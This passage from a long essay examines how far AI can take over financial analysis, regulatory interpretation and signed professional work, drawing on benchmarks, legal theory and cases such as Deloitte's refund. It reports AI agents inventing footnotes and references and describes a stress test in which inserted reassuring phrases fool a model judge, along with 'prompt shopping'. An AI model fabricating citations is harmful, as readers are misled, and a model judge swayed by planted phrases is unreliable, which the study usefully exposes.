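Epoch AI instead had a staff writer pick three tasks from their own job and spend 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each. The first was to rebuild the web version of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. The second task, the closest to an analyst's report, was to turn supplied survey data into an article. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and gave unsupported explanations for the results. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all,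 the draft still had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start again. In the third task, moving a finished article to another website, an agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

This was one person's opinion of three tasks in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. But the exercise measured how long a person needs to repair a draft that looks almost done, which a comparison of finished work does not. If the repair takes longer than writing from scratch, the draft has no value to that person, even if a grader would give it a high mark.

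Some newer finance tests leave more of the judgement to the agent. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) gave agents 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task comes with about 19 files, and the agent has to choose between conflicting sources, make reasonable assumptions and document its work so that a reviewer can follow it. The best system met 57.6% of the experts' criteria. Agents often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They also found evidence that should have changed the decision but did not act on it. An agent might, for example, report that the largest customer can cancel its contract if the company is sold, but leave the sales forecast unchanged. In the valuation above, losing a customer that supplies a fifth of the cash flow would halve the value of the shares, as the missed settlement did.

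GPT-6 Astra ranked first in DeepFinance, at its highest reasoning setting, but ranks 31st on Finance Agent version 2.1. The difference may come from the tasks, the reasoning setting, or the software around the models, since Finance Agent gives every model the same tools and DeepFinance used each developer's own. The top four systems in DeepFinance were also too close to separate statistically. An investment firm choosing a system would learn more from testing the systems on a few of its own past deals than from either ranking.

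### Forecasts, prices and questions

Forecasting companies' next earnings resembles consumer lending in that it produces many results to learn from. Listed US companies report every quarter, so a system that follows 3,000 of them gets 12,000 results a year, each within about three months of the forecast. Judged by the conditions that let lenders automate early, earnings forecasting should be among the first kinds of financial judgement to be automated.

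An accurate forecast may not make money if many investors have it. Suppose a share costs $50 and will rise to $55 when the company announces good results. An investor whose system foresees the results can buy at $50 and gain 10%. If many investors have similar systems, their buying raises the price to $55 before the announcement, and the forecast earns nothing even though it is just as accurate. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) call this effect, in which investors who adopt a technology change the prices it was meant to exploit, reflexivity.

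Koijen and Levy also describe a problem with testing on past data. If a model's training data includes news up to 2025, it covers which companies did well in 2022, so a good "forecast" of 2022 may only be memory. Researchers can use a model trained only on older text, but it is likely to be weaker than the one an investor would use. Koijen and Levy therefore built a real-time test. When a company announces its earnings, the AI system gets the announcement and whatever else investors know at that moment, and has to explain how the share price moves. The feedback is fast, and the answer can't have been in the training data. But the test measures how well the system interprets public news, whereas an analyst who recommends a share has to be right before the news arrives.

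Direct comparisons between AI and professional analysts are rarer than tests of AI alone. AllMind cites one, Deep FinResearch Bench, in which professionals' investment reports scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31. The professionals' modest lead is in the quality of the reports, and a well-argued report can recommend a bad investment.

Returns would be the better measure, but they take a very long time to separate skill from luck. Suppose a fund beats the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and its result in any one year typically lands 10 points above or below that average. After T years, the uncertainty in the measured average is 10/√T points. The fund's advantage is twice as large as the uncertainty, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only when

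T = (2 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 100 years

A fund that cuts its typical swing to 4 points by spreading its money over many unrelated bets still needs 16 years. By then the developer will have replaced the model dozens of times, and each replacement starts a new track record.

Slow feedback limits people just as much. Few fund managers have a 16-year record under unchanged conditions, but investors trust them with money, partly because a person can explain a decision and answer for it. The lack of proof is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow adoption than to think that human judgement is better.

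The same goes for competition. If every fund uses AI to read announcements, none gains an advantage from it, but a fund that stops using it will trade on worse information than its rivals. Reflexivity keeps profits hard to earn, but it doesn't lead funds to return the work to human analysts.

Rare events are a stronger argument for human judgment. The software that learned to approve car loans from calm years did worse than human underwriters when the pandemic came, and every takeover is unusual in some way. But an adviser may work on only several dozen takeovers in a career, while a language model may have read the public filings on thousands. The adviser's advantage is mostly in knowing things that were never filed, such as which bidder dropped out and why, or how the seller's chief executive reacted to a question about the largest customer. A firm could narrow the gap by recording its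 calls and giving an agent the recordings and deal notes, though sellers and their lawyers could object.

Deciding what to ask is the hardest of these skills to test. In a takeover, the seller chooses most of the files the buyer first sees, and the valuable question may be about a missing document. Test designers could have an agent question a simulated seller and give the agent credit for asking about that document. But they would have to know in advance which question was worth asking, and on an unusual deal the analyst's job is to find that out.

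## Applying and interpreting regulations

A self-employed American who works from home can deduct $5 for each square foot of home office, up to 300 square feet. Tax software has calculated deductions like this for decades, but the taxpayer still has to decide whether the office qualifies. It qualifies only if the taxpayer uses it exclusively for the business, so someone who keeps a guest bed there has to judge whether two visits a year disqualify it.

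Applying a rule means working out what it requires when nobody disputes what its words cover, while interpreting it means deciding whether it covers a case the words leave open. Software took over much of the work of applying rules before language models existed. Officials, lawyers and courts still do most of the interpreting, though language models now attempt it.

### Rules that a program can apply

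In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote part of the British Nationality Act as a computer program. Each rule became a conclusion followed by the conditions that make it true. In simplified form, a person is a British citizen if

- the person's place of birth is the United Kingdom,
- the birth came after the Act took effect, and
- at that time a parent was a British citizen or had settled in the country.

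Given these facts, the program gives the same answer every time and can list the rules it used. Most commercial compliance software still works this way, according to *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026).

The program needs a person wherever a condition is a matter of judgement. A parent's "settled" status depends partly on whether they were ordinarily resident in the country, which can be arguable for someone who worked abroad half the year. An adult who applies for citizenship must be of "good character", which can't be decided from a list of facts alone.

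### Open texture

The best-known example of an unsettled rule comes from a 1958 passage by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which the Harvard web page *legal theory* reproduces. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He wrote that a general word like "vehicle" has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of cases that people can argue about.

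The words of a legal rule do not settle every case they might cover, a property Hart called open texture in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rules have to refer to whole classes of things and acts, because nobody could give each person separate instructions, and the people who write them can't foresee every case. For example, a park authority writing rules in 1958 had no reason to think about electric scooters.

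Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought the problem went deeper. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule forbids the memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as concluding that a rule's language alone can never determine an outcome. If so, even the easy cases depend on knowing what the rule is for. Hart's side can answer that a driver looking for a shortcut is an easy case on any view, and that most cases are like this one. How soon this work can be automated depends a lot on how often the hard cases come up.

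Some rules leave almost every case open to interpretation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires investment promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Suppose an advertisement for a cryptocurrency fund announces last year's 40% gain in large type and warns in small type that investors could lose everything. Both statements are true, but the advertisement may still mislead. Sarkar argues that software built for yes-or-no rules either turns such a standard into a checklist, which the advertisement would pass, or ignores the standard altogether.

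The regulator could instead set a minimum size for the warning, which a program can check, but the advertiser could then print it at that size in pale grey. Exact rules take less work to apply but are easier to evade, and they also forbid things nobody meant to ban, such as an ambulance in Hart's park.

### Language models as compliance assessors

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, before selling them. One estimate is that an assessment takes up to two and a half days of work, and another is that it costs €7,500 per system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the reading these assessments require.

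The researchers had a language model write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional systems. Each extract dealt with one article of the Act, on a subject such as risk management, record-keeping or human oversight. They aimed for compliance in a third of the extracts and for some violation in the rest. Six legal experts, a mix of law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, scored the extracts, with three experts rating each one's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Ten language models rated the same extracts on the same scale, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median expert's.

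Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 files. Its weighted kappa with the median was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624 and was usually too lenient, rating 54.2% of the files as more compliant than the experts did and 1.7% as less compliant. When told to be harsh and critical, another model, GPT-4o, became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

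These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The files were also tidier than real ones, each covering one article, and assessors could not ask the company questions. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that a real assessment often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

The results look much worse when the model has to remember the law. Uenal (2026), in *Swiss-Bench SBP-002*, put 395 questions on Swiss law and regulation to ten models in March 2026, in German, French and Italian. The models had no search tool and no copy of the law. The best of them, Qwen 3.5 Plus, answered 38.2% correctly. Results depended heavily on the type of task:

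| Task | Average of ten models | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Translating legal terms | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Deciding a described case | 69.4% | 88.6% |
| Telling Swiss law from similar foreign law | 39.5% | 69.0% |
| Interpreting statutes | 12.6% | 30.4% |
| Spotting false legal claims | 8.3% | 30.2% |
| Answering questions about a regulation | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| Finding gaps in a firm's compliance | 6.4% | 16.9% |

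Much of the low 12.6% result for interpreting statutes probably reflects missing knowledge rather than difficulty with interpretation. Models averaged 44.2% on questions about Swiss federal law, which is widely available online, and 8.0% on the rules of the Swiss financial regulator, which are discussed less. Citations also made up 30% of the mark, so an answer with perfect law and complete coverage but wrong citations would score 0.7, below the 0.8 needed to count as correct. A Swiss compliance officer answering from memory would also lose marks on citations.

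Three language models graded the answers, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also among the ten models tested. Dropping Claude Sonnet 4 as a grader did not change its rank. An independent lawyer checked 100 of Uenal's reference answers and found no legal errors. Uenal left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.4, because of cost and timing. The study is therefore better evidence about models' unaided recall in early 2026 than about what an agent with a legal database can do now.

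Sarkar's benchmark, Principle-Bench (August 2026), tests how well models apply open-ended standards. They must decide whether each of 168 invented promotions for cryptocurrency products meets a British regulatory principle. A language model with 120 billion parameters was right 96% of the time on "fair, clear and not misleading", and 74% of the time on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" for customers.

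Sarkar then inserted reassuring phrases, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", into promotions that broke the rules, and changed nothing else. The model's accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell from 74% to 27%, while its accuracy on the "fair, clear" rule stayed at 92%. Sarkar explains that the model's examples of compliance with the Duty were short factual statements, which anyone can paste into a bad promotion. A claim to "present a fair picture" is harder to fake that way. When a second model from a different developer judged the same edited promotions, the two models agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.16).

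The doctored set contains only 28 promotions across both principles, and Sarkar alone decided the right answers, so the percentages could change a good deal in a larger test. The weakness still matters because firms want their promotions approved, and if a regulator screens promotions with a known model, a firm can rewrite its promotion until that model approves it.

### Small changes in wording

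US judges often ask what a legal term would mean to an ordinary speaker of English, and some have tried asking a chatbot. One case raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", which the contractor's insurance covered. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means, reasoning that a model trained on text ranging from novels to comment threads might reflect how people use it.

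*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea with 138 insurance disputes of the same kind. Another research team had already put these disputes to more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each dispute. The new study gave them to 15 models and phrased the question nine ways. For example, one version asked whether John is covered, "yes or no", another changed this to "no or yes", and another asked whether the model agrees that John is not covered.

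The models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only nine of 2,070 model-dispute pairs. This figure understates their consistency, since one phrasing asks whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered, which confuses people too. Even without the four most disruptive phrasings, the verdict stayed the same across the remaining five in only 33% of disputes. GPT-4 was the steadiest model, giving the same verdict under at least eight phrasings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

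GPT-4's answers to the plainest phrasing predicted the human majority 83% of the time, after the researchers adjusted the cut-off between yes and no to fit the human data. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one insurance dispute, a bathtub cracks and the paint in it ruins the walls, and the policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people agreed.

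Most of the 15 models were small, and none used the long step-by-step reasoning of current systems. The researchers chose them to test Newsom's theory that a huge amount of training text is enough. The later version of the paper, *Prompting from the bench*, warns of "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives the answer the client wants, and show the judge only that one.

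Models can give different answers even to identically worded questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), researchers asked several models 500 hard legal questions, 20 times each. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about which side should win at least once on 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 did so on 50.4%. A careful user could ask a question 20 times and treat an 11 to 9 split as a sign that it may be close. But the split reflects the model's own randomness, and two judges might still agree on the case.

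### How well do experts agree with one another?

The legal experts in AIReg-Bench also disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for any number of raters. On one credit-scoring file, one expert rated compliance very unlikely (1) and the other two rated it very likely (5).

The best model's score of 0.863 measures its agreement with the median of three experts, while the experts' 0.651 measures agreement among individuals. The median is easier to match because it cancels some of each expert's quirks, so the higher score doesn't show that the model beat the lawyers.

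A fairer yardstick is how well a fourth expert would have matched the panel. Suppose that each score is a shared reading of the file plus that expert's personal error, that the errors are independent, and that any two experts correlate at a. A new expert's correlation with the average of k others is then

a ÷ √(a + (1 − a)/k)

With a = 0.651 and k = 3, this gives 0.74. Five of the ten models scored higher. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently strict and the other consistently generous. Agreement among the remaining experts was 0.786, which raises the figure from 0.74 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just above that, and GPT-5 scored the same. The calculation is rough because it treats three different statistics as interchangeable, and because the models' scores would also change if the two experts left the panel. Still, it suggests that the best models of 2025 matched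 the panel about as well as another legal expert would have.

A study of the Thai bar exam shows that a model can match the panel and still be wrong. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 language models the same 15 essays to grade, along with the official grading regulation and a reference answer. The regulation was clear about how to grade ten of the essays, and on those the examiners agreed with one another as closely as three leading models agreed among themselves (0.75 for each group).

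The other five essays answered a question about when a company is bound by what its director signs. Some students reached the correct conclusion without citing the section that decides it, and the regulation sets no deduction for that omission. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Agreement among the examiners fell to −0.34, which is worse than chance. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the majority's range, and none consistently graded like the dissenting examiner.

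A benchmark that scores models against the average expert would score the reading of the 22 as correct and the dissenter's as an error, although nothing in the regulation shows that the dissenter was wrong. On an unsettled point, a high score therefore shows that a model follows the common reading. That reading is useful to a client who wants to know what most examiners would do, but it gives no warning to a client whose case goes before the strict one.

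Even experts at the top of the legal profession disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) collects 489 US Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with a majority opinion and a dissent written from the same record. The benchmark treats the Court's decision as the correct answer, so a model that sided with the four dissenters in a five-to-four case would be marked wrong. The Supreme Court mostly takes cases that lower courts found hard, so the sample is weak evidence of how often experts disagree on ordinary regulatory questions.

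### Waiting for a ruling

Lenders could automate early because they find out whether borrowers repay or default. Someone who interprets a regulation may never find out whether they were right. A company has to act on its reading of a rule now, and an official or a court may settle the question years later, if anyone ever challenges the company. Developers of AI that interprets regulations therefore have few settled answers to train or test it on. The EU AI Act is an extreme case, because when Marino and colleagues ran their test, no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards that will spell out its duties were unfinished.

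The problem may also be one of principle. Until the park authority or a court rules on whether electric scooters are vehicles, there may be no correct answer for a model to find, because the ruling creates the answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly objects that Judge Newsom's experiment, in asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", assumes there is one correct answer. Most critics have attacked only the further assumption that the chatbot can supply it.

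A lawyer who advises a company before the ruling doesn't know the answer either, and the company pays for an informed estimate. A model need only estimate as well as the lawyer does, at a lower price. This reply is persuasive for written questions like those in AIReg-Bench. It's weaker where the lawyer has spoken to the regulator and knows which practices currently worry its staff, since no model can read that in a document.

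Another reply is that a model can predict how an official will rule. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that for a client the law is a prediction of what courts will do. An uncertain prediction can still be worth money. Suppose changing a product to satisfy the strict reading of a rule would cost $2 million, and an adverse ruling would cost $8 million. The company should change the product if the chance of an adverse ruling is above 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

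The company then needs probabilities it can trust. In Principle-Bench, the model's stated confidence was off by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. Sarkar cut the gap to between 4 and 10 points by adjusting the confidence scores with 20 promotions whose correct verdicts were known, but a new law doesn't yet have 20 known verdicts to use.

Prediction should work best where officials decide many similar cases quickly. US Customs has published thousands of rulings on which tariff code covers which product, and a model can learn from them. People rarely ask for a ruling when the answer is obvious, so the published cases lean towards the difficult ones. Regulators can also create examples by publishing guidance. Once the EU's technical standards are final, a company that meets them will be presumed to comply with the Act, so part of the work will change from interpreting the law to applying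 a standard.

Hart objected that Holmes's theory leaves out how officials themselves use the law. A judge can't settle a case by predicting the decision, because the judge has to make it. This matters little to a company that only wants advice, but it's a serious problem for a government that wants software to rule on cases. If customs officers simply accepted a model's proposed rulings, the next model would be trained on them, and a mistake could enter the body of rulings without anyone having judged it. Advice on regulations therefore seems likely to be automated before the rulings themselves, leaving aside the rules on who may give legal advice.

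### Lawyers and governments already use it

Law firms and compliance departments now use language models for legal research, contract analysis and reading regulations, as Uenal notes, and the American Bar Association points lawyers to the leading models for help with writing briefs. In most of these uses, the models assist people rather than replace them. A lawyer can check in a minute that a cited section exists and contains the quoted words, but checking whether the model's reading of an unclear section is sensible takes nearly as long as interpreting it from scratch. The models therefore save the most time on work that was already routine.

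Several US agencies use AI in making rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to analyse public comments on proposed rules. The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool called SweetREX, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, which warns that private contractors build many such systems under purchasing rules that often require little disclosure of how the systems work.

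The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing, according to one person who attended. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can take months or years. He told colleagues that the rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough." By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished.

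The demonstration went less well than the presenter's figures suggest. When an audience member proposed a topic, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that people would have to obey. The presenter described much of the explanatory preamble as "word salad" that a machine could supply.

The preamble to a rule matters in US law because an agency has to show that it reached its decision by reasoning, and courts can strike down the rule if it didn't. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies must often disclose how AI contributed, since they already have to explain the assumptions behind any computer model they rely on, but accepts that the duty may not cover every use. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*,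 reports concern that agencies will find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and defend. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn such decisions. If that happened often, agencies would lose much of the time AI had saved them.

A draft is only as safe as the people who review it, though supporters of the plan can fairly say that officials have always copied old preambles and that a first draft commits nobody to anything. The department had 57,000 employees in January 2025 and has since lost almost 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. Quick drafting can also shift work to the companies that must follow the rules. If a pipeline rule requires operators to act "promptly" after a leak, and no one at the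 department has thought about what that means, every operator has to pay a lawyer to guess until a court decides.

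## Work that needs a named person to answer for it

A pipeline operator that pays a lawyer to interpret a vague rule can sue the lawyer if the advice is negligent. The law allows only licensed people to do some kinds of work, even if the customer would accept someone else, and they risk their money and their licence if they do it badly. Such rules could keep people in skilled work even after software can do it as well as they can.

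### Three acts the law reserves

An audit opinion is an auditor's statement on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. An engineer's seal is a stamp by which the engineer takes responsibility for a design. The law treats both much as it treats legal advice.

| Act | Who may do it | What the person risks | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a UK company's audit opinion | A registered auditor; at a firm, the partner in charge signs personally | A fine, a ban, or prosecution for knowingly or recklessly signing a misleading report | Any share of the preparation, if the auditor reviews it properly |
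| Giving legal advice | In most US states, a licensed lawyer; in England anyone may advise, but only authorised people and firms may run a client's court case | A negligence claim and loss of the licence | Research and drafting and, at one English firm, most steps of a small claim |
| Sealing a structural drawing | In US states, a licensed engineer who did or supervised the work | A negligence claim and loss of the licence | Calculate the forces, check them against the building code and produce the drawing |

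These rules make a named person responsible for the work, but they mostly don't restrict who or what prepares it. Audit partners have long relied on junior staff to match invoices and read contracts, and the signature rule doesn't stop software from doing that instead.

The personal signature on a British audit is fairly new. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the Act changed the earlier law to carry out a European directive. Section 503, *Signature of auditor's report*, now requires the partner in charge to sign "in his own name, for and on behalf of the auditor".

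An engineer's seal doesn't prove that anyone checked the design. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods. This was changed during construction so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the changed drawings without calculating whether the connections could carry it, and Missouri later took away two engineers' licences. A program could have done the calculation in seconds, but someone had to notice that it was needed.

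### What the signer still has to check

Most auditors have not yet handed the core of their work to AI. Staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), found that firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research, according to CalCPA. The board's acting chair, George Botic, cited a survey in which 21% of firms already used it and mentioned academic work on a "one-click audit", according to the law firm King & Spalding.

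*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, uses examples from an imaginary firm to show how auditors might rely on AI tools. In one, a language model summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considers a more complex system that might make the reading unnecessary, but doubts that current models are consistent enough.

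In another example, software reads the company's contracts, scores each for the risk that the company has recorded the revenue wrongly, and passes those with high scores to the auditor for testing. This saves more labour, but a risky contract that the software scores too low may never reach a person. Auditors also tested only a sample of contracts before AI, so the software is an improvement if it chooses a better sample than they did.

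Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours and software does 95% of the work. People do the remaining 50 hours, which include tasks such as counting stock in the warehouse. They also have to check the software's work, since even the best models get many financial questions wrong.

| Work the software does | Hours for a person to do it | How a person checks it | Hours to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match 10,000 payments to bank records | 500 | Trace 300 of them again | 25 |
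| Read contracts and minutes and write notes | 300 | Read them, without writing notes | 150 |
| Estimate which customers won't pay | 150 | Make a separate estimate and compare | 150 |
| Total | 950 | | 325 |

Together with the 50 hours that people kept, the audit now takes 375 hours of human work. The software does 95% of the preparation, but the hours fall by only 62.5%. The formula is

human hours remaining = (1 − s) + s × v

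where s is the share of the work that software does and v is the time needed to check a piece of work, divided by the time needed to do it. The saving disappears when v reaches 1, as it does for the customer estimates.

Payments take little work to check because a reviewer can check a random sample instead of every one. If 1% of the matches were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time, even with a million payments. Sampling doesn't work for a single large estimate, because the signer needs to know whether that particular figure is right.

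The saving in money can disappear before the saving in time, because checking takes experienced staff, who cost more. If junior staff cost £60 an hour and experienced reviewers cost £180, the original preparation cost £60,000. Now the firm pays £3,000 for the remaining junior work and £58,500 for checking, so the audit costs slightly more than before, even if the software is free. For the firm to save money, a reviewer who costs three times as much as a junior has to check work in less than a third of the time the junior would take to do it.

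The example somewhat overstates the added checking, because experienced staff already review juniors' work and the firm was already paying for some of those 325 hours. Even so, halving the checking time would save 162 hours, while automating the last 50 hours of work would save at most 50.

### The UK Civil Service study

In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) studied how much of British civil servants' work AI could take over and what would be left for people. They used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 civil service job adverts from 2018 to 2026. Eight models then scored each task from 0 to 1 for the share of its content that current AI could perform, and the researchers averaged the scores.

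After weighting to match the actual workforce, the average role scored 36.3%. Multiplying each salary by its role's score gives £7.5 billion of a £21.1 billion pay bill. This measures exposure, not expected savings. The scores also depend on the date, as earlier versions of two of the models rated tasks about 0.1 lower.

Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service also scored 71 of the tasks. Their average scores closely tracked the models' average scores, with a correlation of 0.89. But individual reviewers disagreed a great deal. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.361, well below the 0.651 among the legal experts who assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act.

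Scores ranged only from 0.30 to 0.37 across the grades, so on this measure senior officials' work is not much harder for AI than junior officials' work, even though it carries more responsibility.

Responsibility mattered much more in a second exercise, in which a language model had to redesign 80 real teams after each lost one post. The researchers told it that a task cannot be automated away if it needs

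- a person to be physically present,
- a specific person's accountability or legal authority,
- trust built through a continuing human relationship, or
- judgement on a contested question of values that has no single correct answer.

Cutting posts removed about 5% of the teams' weekly hours, and the model assigned a further 9.2% to AI. It then filled nearly all the freed time with new work for people, equal to 7.2% of the original hours. Of the 541 additions, 39% involved checking AI output or handling cases it couldn't resolve, and 12% involved accountability or legal authority. Junior posts fell by 13.6%, while senior posts rose by 1.5%. The model's usual reasons for cutting a role were that it carried little accountability or overlapped with colleagues' work.

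This exercise can't show that accountability blocks automation, because the researchers wrote that assumption into the instructions. They also told the model to fill spare time only with work that needs a human. They ran the exercise once per team, and no manager reviewed the results. Another model, which wasn't told where the added checking tasks came from, rated them about 0.5 on average, so AI might later do much of the checking too.

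There is some evidence that exposure to AI already affects recruitment. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, employers advertised 10.4% fewer posts, relative to the earlier level, in groups of jobs with exposure one standard deviation above average. Ledingham and colleagues did not observe which departments used AI, so something else may have caused the fall.

### Garfield.Law and the Deloitte refund

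In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The system takes each step only after the client approves it, and it may not propose case law, an area where the regulator sees a high risk of invented cases. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that the firm does not advise clients on whether they are likely to win.

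Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. But they can't be reading every document closely. The Law Gazette reported a price of £2 for a letter, which would pay for only 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour. The solicitors have to rely on the design of the system, checks on samples of its output, and the insurance, much as a lender answers for a credit model without reading each application.

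Deloitte's Australian firm charged the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that helps run welfare penalties. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes three academic references in Deloitte's report that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A welfare academic told a journalist about the errors, and the department passed the journalist's questions to Deloitte. The corrected version dropped more than a dozen false references and footnotes but kept the recommendations.

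Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the report's price, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Looking up a few dozen references takes perhaps a day, so the time needed for checking doesn't explain the failure. The law doesn't require a licence to write consultancy reports, and a rule like section 503 might have made one partner more careful. But the Hyatt engineers missed a calculation on which lives depended, even though they could have lost their licences.

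### How long the barrier can last

Regulators in 2026 are allowing firms to use AI while keeping personal responsibility in place. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) confirms that accountability for audit quality does not change when a firm uses AI. In June the UK accountancy bodies published a draft ethics statement on AI, and ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* says accountability stays constant as other things change. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* reports that the FRC is also setting up a "sandbox" where firms can test audit technology with the regulator's input.

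Parliament required a partner's own signature in 2006, and it could later accept a firm's signature again, or a certificate for the software. But the 2006 change increased personal responsibility, and regulators have shown little sign of wanting to reduce it. They are more likely to accept less checking per signature. The FRC's imaginary firm already treats the decision to skip the board minutes as depending on how consistent the models are, which a firm can measure.

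Enforcement can weaken without any change in the law. The PCAOB's inspection reports on the four largest US audit firms improved sharply this year, according to an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Its author can't tell whether the firms got better or political pressure made the regulator more lenient. If the cause was political pressure, partners take less risk when they sign an audit, whether or not AI was used in it.

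Insurers could also provide some of the protection that a signature gives clients. If an AI system mishandles one debt claim in 100 and each mistake costs the client £2,000, cover costs about £20 a claim plus the insurer's margin. After a few thousand claims, the insurer knows the error rate well. Audits of large companies are much harder to insure because failures are rare and very costly. If every audit partner uses the same software, one flaw could also affect hundreds of audits in the same year.

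Defenders of the barrier point out that a machine can't be punished because it has no licence, savings or freedom to lose, so the threat that makes a professional careful has no effect on it. But the firm that chose the software can be punished instead, and it can test a system on thousands of past cases before relying on it. The penalty is too small, though. Deloitte lost 22% of its fee, and a firm that expects to lose that much on the rare occasions when someone notices an error has little reason to check more.

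Punishing individuals more harshly also has a drawback. Peirce (2024), a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, asked whether a stricter liability rule for auditors would discourage people from entering the profession or taking on quality-control roles. The concern is greater if a partner must answer for work that software did and nobody had time to check. Few good auditors would want that job, and those who took it might treat their signature as a formality.

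The public may still want a person to blame, especially after a building collapses, even if software makes fewer mistakes than engineers do. This is probably the longest-lasting reason to keep a named signer. But it protects very few jobs, since one partner can sign many audits and a handful of solicitors can answer for thousands of debt claims. The number of people working under the signer depends mostly on how much work it takes to check what is signed. Small debt claims already need little checking, while a valuation or an unusual structural connection still needs a lot.

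Competent signers may become scarce. Firms that use software for the 950 hours in the audit example will hire fewer juniors, and juniors become reviewers by doing that work. Ledingham and colleagues raise the same concern about the Civil Service, where cutting junior posts may erode the experience needed to oversee AI. A firm could pay trainees to redo a share of the software's work, which would give them practice and check the software, but their wages would add to the cost of automation.

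## Robots built for one construction task

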